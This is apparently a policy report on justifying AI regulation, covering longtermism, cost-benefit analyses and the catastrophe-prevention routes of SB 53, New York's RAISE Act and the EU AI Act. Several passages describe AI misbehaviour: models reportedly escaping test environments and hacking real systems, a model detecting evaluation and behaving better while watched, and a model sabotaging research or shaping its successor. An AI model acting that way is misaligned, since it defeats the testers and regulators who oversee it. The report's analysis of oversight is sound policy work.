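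These criticisms apply mainly to what this report calls strong longtermism, which is close to how the position paper defines longtermism. They are much weaker against the case for regulating AI to protect people alive today, which doesn't multiply anything by an endless future. The complaint about subjective probabilities is also weaker than it seems, because governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war even though they have no long record of such wars from which to calculate a frequency.

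Loi and colleagues also argue that violations of human rights could erode democracy, and that a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate a response to threats to society's existence. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one through a misaligned AI system, and say that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They may be right, but they acknowledge that this supposed bias needs empirical research, and their causal chain is at least as hard to test as the forecasts they criticise. Their case for protecting rights is stronger without it, since a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm has a complaint whether or not democracy survives.

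The paper also argues that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns. That is plausible when the focus leads to speeches and research grants, but much less so when it leads to binding laws on frontier models, which can delay products and add costs. Newsom cited the burden on companies as a reason for his veto.

AlgorithmWatch proposes replacing the longtermist approach with assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, a larger role for affected communities, and investigations of particular systems. Its research on elections in Germany and Switzerland found that the safeguards in language models did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A legislature could require companies to fix such a failure without forming a view about AGI.

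### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

If warnings about extinction divert legislators from deepfakes and chatbots, then defending AI laws by appeal to catastrophe reduces the number of laws that prevent present harm. Many critics believe this happens. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out catastrophic risks.

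The best-known statement of the worry about doomsday talk is Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to develop one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves out other communities.

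Price replies mainly that the burden of proof depends on which error would be worse, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks that anyone who wants to set aside a risk of extinction therefore needs an exceptionally strong case, and he finds none in the editorial. He suggests that commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights might be a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species.

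This is a good reply to the editorial's description of the warnings as fearmongering. It doesn't answer the complaint about who gets heard, because a company can benefit from talking about a real risk. It also doesn't show whether the distraction happens, which is an empirical question.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains how warnings about extinction could either reduce or increase attention to discrimination. If there is a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, more attention to extinction leaves less for discrimination. But the warnings might also make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, including discrimination. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, cites two early studies that favour the second possibility, though he considers neither conclusive. One found that attention and resources for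 AI ethics grew during 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about catastrophic risk. The other found that people who had read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three later, larger online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

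Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

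The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should also lower concern about immediate harms. The table shows their effect on ratings of those harms. The adjusted *p*-value, corrected for the number of tests, indicates how easily chance could produce a difference that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

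| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results offers some evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, which had a larger sample, did not reproduce it. Participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought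 the immediate harms more likely.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make members of the public stop caring about bias or deepfakes, at least in the short run, but they are weaker evidence about legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Loi and colleagues believe that money has already shifted, and cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. But this funding doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to protecting people's rights.

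The two kinds of concern can also support the same law. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Mandatory red teaming would help catch toxic output today, and would also show how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. The argument is weaker for narrower rules. A ban on using AI to undress people in photographs does little to restrain a system that seeks power, and a job applicant who faces a biased algorithm gets little help from a limit on the computing power used for training.

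### A cost-benefit case that counts only the living

Some proposed laws cost more than their present benefits can justify, so their supporters have to appeal to catastrophe. Even then, they may not need to appeal to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue this using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money and which American agencies already have to carry out for major regulations.

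Ord estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. If these estimates are right, an American alive today would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

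Shulman and Thornley propose a package of government programmes to reduce the danger. Its estimated costs over ten years are as follows.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
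| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance work | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They allow a margin and put the cost at less than $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The value of that reduction follows in five steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
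2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might not arrive until the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion.

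The package therefore passes the test even if it costs the full $400 billion and we ignore the benefits to foreigners and future generations. Several of the inputs are also deliberately conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

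The result still depends on how much the package reduces the risk. On the cautious figures, the benefit to living Americans falls below $400 billion if the reduction is smaller than about 0.077 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. The paper's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement rather than an estimate derived from the effects of the individual programmes. The paper claims that, across many imagined worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. That seems reasonable for a package of this size.

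### The charge that longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley avoid the longtermist argument partly because they think it would justify far more than its supporters usually want. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, a tiny cut in existential risk is worth extreme sacrifices from people alive today. A government that followed this reasoning might pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that carried even a slight risk. It might build self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that someone could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks.

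Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. Most voters care somewhat about future generations, but not enough to support it. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics, rather than treat it as a first step towards greater demands.

They also argue that longtermists would give up little by doing so, because the cheapest measures remove most of the risk and later ones achieve less. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, the combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance lower the total to 0.5%. A monitoring network that halves the second then lowers it to 0.25%, so the network removes only half as much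 risk as it would have alone. For projects that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges, governments could spend whatever citizens are willing to contribute. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

This reassurance is less convincing for AI than for pathogens because the calculation counts only deaths. It assigns no value to preventing permanent subjugation without mass killing, however much living people would pay to avoid it.

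Ord, whose estimates supply the risks in the calculation, rejects the charge of overshooting. He points out that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without relying on the number of future people. For example, someone might see humanity as a partnership between generations and feel that their own generation has a duty not to break it. Valuing people equally across time also doesn't commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice. Most people think that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, yet they accept limits on what a state may force some citizens to give up for others. A longtermist can accept the same limits and also take account of what voters will tolerate. Ord's own proposal was modest. He wanted the world to spend at least 100 times as much on existential risk as it did, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps to aim later for 1% of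 world output.

The defence of the paper was that the charge applies only to the best-known longtermist argument, which is based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Other arguments may avoid overshooting, but a government can't use them to work out how much a measure has to reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs, as it can with cost-benefit analysis.

Ord is right that a longtermist can consistently refuse to impose extreme burdens, but that refusal depends on a separate principle about how the state may treat living people. A government that accepts this principle has to justify a strict AI law to those people, even if it also appeals to trillions of future lives. That appeal then counts for less in deciding how strict the law should be.

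### What the calculation does not show about AI laws

The calculation covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and AI accounts for only about 3% of the estimated cost. About 94% is for preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley can justify that spending without appealing to a catastrophe that kills billions. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. COVID-19 and the 1918 flu give some idea of how often such pandemics occur, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes. Evidence that the whole package is worth its cost is therefore only weak evidence that the AI measures are.

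The AI component also consists of funding for research and policy work, not rules that bind developers. On the cautious figures, $10 billion of such work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000. A strict law burdens companies with compliance and may delay useful products, a harm to the living that Bostrom has also stressed. Shulman and Thornley mention very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy, because it could deprive people of cures for diseases. Their argument may still support some AI laws, but someone has to make the case for each law separately.

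In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) does a similar calculation for AI alone. In his main model, he gives future generations no value and asks what share of national income people should spend on reducing the risk to themselves. He assumes a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's income would remove half of the removable risk. At $10 million per life, adjusted for the delay, eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's income. With these figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade.

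The answer depends on how effective the spending is. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if the value of removing the risk, multiplied by a measure of the spending's effectiveness, exceeds 1. With the main figures, the value is 0.6 and the effectiveness is about 5, so the product is about 3. If the spending were five times less effective, the product would be about 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing, even though the risk would be just as high.

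Because the true figures are unknown, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk of extinction and none to all for the share of that risk that spending could remove. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65% is not the probability that heavy spending is justified. The results show that a selfish person has reason to pay a great deal if they think the risk is real and reducible, but may have reason to pay nothing if they doubt it is reducible.

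A legal argument reaches a similar conclusion without putting a price on lives. Druzin and colleagues contend that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human existence. They base this duty on the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them, and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. If the argument succeeds, states owe the duty to people now alive, and no premise about distant generations is needed. A state that accepted the duty would still have to find out which rules make a catastrophe less likely.

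## The routes by which a law could prevent a catastrophe

A law can make a catastrophe less likely only if it changes what particular people do, such as engineers who stop a training run, officials who refuse permission for one, or thieves who fail to steal a model. Each change is a step on a route from the law to a safer world, and the route fails if any step fails. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded (an invented figure), a route with three steps would work about half the time, one with six about a quarter of the time, and one with ten about a tenth of the time.

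Some laws could prevent a catastrophe directly, by stopping or delaying a dangerous system. Others mainly make it easier to pass or enforce a stronger law later. Laws against present harms might also help if those harms make a catastrophe more likely.

### A power to stop a dangerous model

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. In November he outlined a federal law for this purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a general pause, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

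The proposal has five parts. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the other four. Government or licensed private testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy a model whose safety had not advanced along with its capabilities.

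This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June called for a power to block deployment, backed by fines tied to a developer's global revenue. Extending the power to training matters because a system can do harm before anyone releases it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments over the summer, and that some hacked into real systems.

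For a power to block to prevent a catastrophe, six things have to happen:

1. The developer reports the planned training run or the new model, and gives testers full access.
2. The testers recognise the danger.
3. An official uses the power to block the system.
4. The developer obeys, including in its own laboratories.
5. Researchers make the system safe before the block ends, or officials keep the block in place.
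6. Other developers who could build an equally dangerous system hold back too.

Recognising the danger may be the hardest of these. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a decision to block a training run has to rest on earlier models and on forecasts of what the new one could do. Once the model exists, it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Developers can also tune their models to pass known tests. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, adds that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or of the situations in which a model might use them. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

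Miotti would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a large model is safe before they build it. But Miotti also thinks that nobody knows how to control AI systems as capable as people, so the requirement would in effect ban such systems, at least until somebody found a way to control them.

Miotti also wants a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on the computation used to train a single system. Officials could apply this cap without judging what a model might do. It would also be very strict. Anthropic's June proposal, as Quartz (2026) described it, covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so Miotti would forbid most models trained with more than a tenth of the computation at which Anthropic's rules would begin. But a cap on training computation can miss some of the gains developers make by improving a model after its main training run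 or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

Officials have already acted against a leading developer. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the Trump administration used export controls in June to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, a danger they could examine in the finished model. Stopping a training run because of what the model might become would take more confidence in the testers' forecasts. Officials would also have to act quickly, and Miotti proposes regular drills in which regulators time how long they need to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

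Blocking a system is of limited use if the system becomes no safer in the meantime. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small if they train models carefully, study what happens inside them and hold them back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the same of future ones without argument. A block of a few months may be enough if careful engineering can make advanced AI safe. Otherwise, the block prevents a catastrophe only while it remains in force.

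The power also has to reach everyone who could build a similar system, and an American law would not bind a Chinese company. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. An American block that lasted longer than that would need either China's cooperation or measures to keep Chinese developers behind, and Amodei wants the United States to pursue both.

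A power to block AI models can also improve safety without being used. CyberScoop reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but prefers holding back models that lack matching safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. If developers do the safety work in advance to avoid a delay, testers have fewer dangerous systems to catch. But the testers must still be good enough that a company cannot pass with poor safeguards.

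Lawsuits give companies a similar reason to be careful. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that obeyed the new law but failed to take reasonable care would still be liable for the resulting harm. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough without regulation. A company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue it after human extinction, so the threat of damages does the least to deter the worst outcomes.

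### A wait before AI helps to build better AI

The waiting period in Amodei's proposal is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and he suggests that the law set it at 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. During that time, staff may use a new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make later models more capable.

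Competition explains much of the difference. Anthropic has also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made all of them wait wouldn't change who is ahead, so it could require more than any of them would risk doing alone.

This route depends on four conditions. The developer has to admit that its new model is much more capable than the last. It has to keep its engineers from using the model for capability research, and outsiders can hardly check this without access to the company. Safety researchers have to find and fix faults during the wait, and rival developers have to wait as well.

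A wait slows progress by less than its full length, because the old model keeps working. Let *W* be the length of the wait, *s*₀ the speed of research with the old model and *s*₁ the speed with the new one. The work that researchers do during the wait would have taken them *W* × *s*₀/*s*₁ with the new model. They therefore lose

*W* × (1 − *s*₀/*s*₁).

A 90-day wait delays the next generation by about 8 days if the new model would speed up research by 10%, by 45 days if it would double the speed, and by 81 days if it would make research ten times faster. The rule therefore causes little delay when AI contributes little to research, and the most when self-improvement is fastest. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure appears to compare AI help with none, so the newest model probably speeds up research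 by less than that relative to its predecessor, and a wait would currently delay progress by less than half its length.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes that getting from the take-off of self-improvement to the level of capability he fears would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, an assumption he considers optimistic.

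Over six generations, waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. That is enough time for some safety research but not obviously enough to solve the problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Six waits of that length would add at most four and a half years.

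AI Futures Project also gives a reason for waiting that depends less on how people use the time. A sufficiently capable model might sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own aims, and waiting delays the point at which companies give research work to such a model.

### Weaker laws as preparation for stronger ones

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which analyzes state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest US state bills failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law. These laws change little directly, so the case that they protect against catastrophe must rest largely on what they make possible later.

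Some people who want an international ban on superintelligent AI support weak laws as a step toward one. They don't expect such laws to do much about an AI system with dangerous goals. But regulators who administer a weak law learn who can build advanced systems and how to oversee them. The law may also reveal a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI incident that could move governments to act. Politicians who have passed one AI law might accept a stricter one more easily, though the evidence for this is mixed.

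A route through a warning shot requires the danger to appear first in a survivable form. Four links then have to hold. Staff at a company have to notice the dangerous behaviour, someone has to report it, officials or the public have to understand how serious it is, and the legislature has to pass a stricter law in time. If the new law creates a power to block dangerous models, the six links of that route follow, making ten in all.

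Mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities is one of the more promising of the weaker measures. It might catch a serious fault before a model is released, and legislators can use the results to learn what models can do, without waiting for an accident. A later law could use the same tests to require a shutdown once a model passed a threshold. All of this depends on tests that models can't recognise and developers can't game.

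Incident reporting relies more on luck, because there might be no serious incident before the catastrophe, or staff might fail to notice one. It is encouraging that over the summer models broke into real systems without causing a catastrophe, and the public found out. But legislation can stall even after the public learns of an incident. Amodei was still asking Congress for a law in November.

Whistleblower protection lets employees reveal dangers that their company would rather hide, and it places very little burden on anyone else. But its effect on extinction risk is probably small, because it only adds to the evidence that might persuade a government to act.

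Requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test their models and respond to danger, would probably achieve even less. Most leading developers already publish one. Publication lets outsiders press for improvements, but if the law also makes the promises binding, companies have a reason to promise less. Miotti points out that early frameworks let a company break its own commitments if it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. A binding rule could remove that exception, but only if the legislature decided what the framework had to contain.

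Advance notice of large training runs does almost nothing by itself to prevent a catastrophe, because officials also need the power to stop a dangerous run. Notice is useful as the first step in blocking a run, so a legislature that expects to create that power later might want the reporting system in place beforehand.

A public body that sets safety standards could do more, because companies could copy good practice from it and a later law could give it new powers without having to create an institution first. Amodei, for example, suggests letting the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary.

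Security rules and chip export controls can reduce the risk without any later law. If a developer protects its models well, criminals can't steal one and remove its safeguards, and rivals can't catch up by copying it. The leading company might then feel able to spend longer on safety. But rules strict enough to stop the most skilled thieves would be a heavy burden on developers and might still fail. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, which gives some idea of how much work a serious standard would involve.

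Export controls require chip makers and their dealers to refuse certain foreign sales. Foreign developers then have less computing power and fall further behind, which gives the leaders room to slow down and makes it easier for a few companies or governments to agree on a pause. The controls have unusually broad support because they appeal both to people who fear advanced AI and to people who want their own country to build it first. But the second group wants to use the lead to go faster. And an American company far ahead of its Chinese competitors may still be only a few months ahead of other American companies, so much of the pressure to hurry remains.

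### Present harms as risk factors

Laws on today's uses of AI could also prevent a catastrophe by removing some of its causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, describes several ways this might happen.

One route is through public information. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, often by making them angry. This leaves the public more divided and less well informed, which makes it harder for politicians to agree on laws against any major danger. It also means fewer people follow health advice in a pandemic, as happened when false claims about vaccines spread during COVID-19. These divisions might let an engineered disease overwhelm a country that could otherwise have contained it.

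Other paths to catastrophe involve the power of governments and companies. Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may neglect safety, spend less on other dangers and become more likely to fight a war, which could turn nuclear. AI surveillance could help a repressive government make its rule permanent. Large technology companies can also resist states that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement.

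The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes helps to show which laws could matter here. In a decisive catastrophe, a highly capable AI system overwhelms humanity in a sudden event. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's institutions, until a further shock causes a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

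A law against a decisive catastrophe can concentrate on the few companies able to build a system that could cause one, but it may have only one chance to work. An accumulative catastrophe would come from the conduct of thousands of companies and agencies, so officials could not prevent it by blocking a single training run, and each law could remove only a small part of the danger. But a legislature could see whether its early laws were working and correct its mistakes. Researchers can measure whether a rule on social media reduces hostility between voters, though not whether less hostility prevents a collapse.

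Use-based laws affect some of these paths much more than others. A ban on police use of mass facial recognition removes a tool that a repressive government would want, and may leave fewer companies with the equipment and experience to supply it. But a government set on repression would repeal the ban, so the law helps mainly if it makes such a government less likely to gain power or slower to consolidate it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that even established democracies often fail to protect people's rights in their own surveillance programmes.

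Rules on recommendation systems and deepfakes could help prevent a catastrophe by improving public information. For this to work, platforms would have to change what they show, users would have to become better informed or less hostile as a result, and this would have to help governments and citizens respond better to a crisis. Each step is plausible, but polarisation has many causes besides AI, and a well-informed public can still elect a government that handles a crisis badly.

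Laws against biased hiring or lending software do the least to prevent a catastrophe. They might preserve some trust in institutions, but unfair treatment by employers and banks long predates AI, and one such law must have a tiny effect on a country's ability to survive a pandemic or a war. Laws on hiring, credit or policing also do little about military competition between states.

### The routes compared

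For each law, the table counts the changes in behaviour that have to follow once it is in force. A longer route isn't always worse, since six reliable links can be better than three doubtful ones. The choice of the weakest link in each route is a judgement.

| Type of law | Route to a lower risk | Links | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block training or release | Stops a dangerous system directly | 6 | Testers recognise the danger in time |
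| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | Slows self-improvement directly | 4 | Researchers make good use of the delay |
| Testing, incident reporting and whistleblower rules | Reveal a warning shot, which leads to a power to block | 10 | The legislature acts in time |
| Security rules | Prevent theft of models and ease the pressure to race | 2 against misuse, 3 against racing | Developers keep out the most skilled thieves |
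| Chip export controls | Hold back foreign rivals, so that the leaders can slow down | 3 | The leaders use their advantage to slow down |
| Limits on AI surveillance | Make permanent repression harder | 3 | A later government keeps the limits |
| Rules on recommendation systems and deepfakes | Improve society's response to a crisis | 3 | Users become better informed or less hostile |
| Rules against bias in hiring and credit | Preserve trust in institutions, which helps in a crisis | 3 | Fairer decisions noticeably increase trust |

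## What present laws require and whether they change developers' conduct

Most of these routes begin with a change in what developers do, which is easier to observe than the later steps because companies publish documents, postpone releases, report accidents and pay fines. This section looks for such changes under three laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the rules in the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

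### What the three laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill called SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies have to:

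- publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they use, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using models internally;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release of each new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
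- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and not punish them for reporting.

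SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe sets the threshold at 5 billion deaths, which is 100 million times higher. A legislator could therefore support the law to prevent a disaster on the scale of a plane crash, without having any opinion about extinction.

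New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet bind developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act.

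The EU's rules cover more models and give companies less choice. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts gave the Commission in July 2025, suggests reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

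| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
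| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

### How little the laws forbid

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a dangerous model, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work, releasing the model without them breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise and can weaken the promise later if it publishes the change and a justification.

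SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to keep a means of shutting down their models and to hire outside auditors every year, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 requires neither. It does require companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but they can comply by disclosing that the evaluators played little part.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that could receive it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover them. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and no product to sell could hide an accident without risking a fine under the law.

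European law gives officials more power. Developers have to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion is €600 million. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to letting officials block a dangerous model. But it protects only the European market, so a developer that withdrew a model there could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one.

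### What developers were already doing

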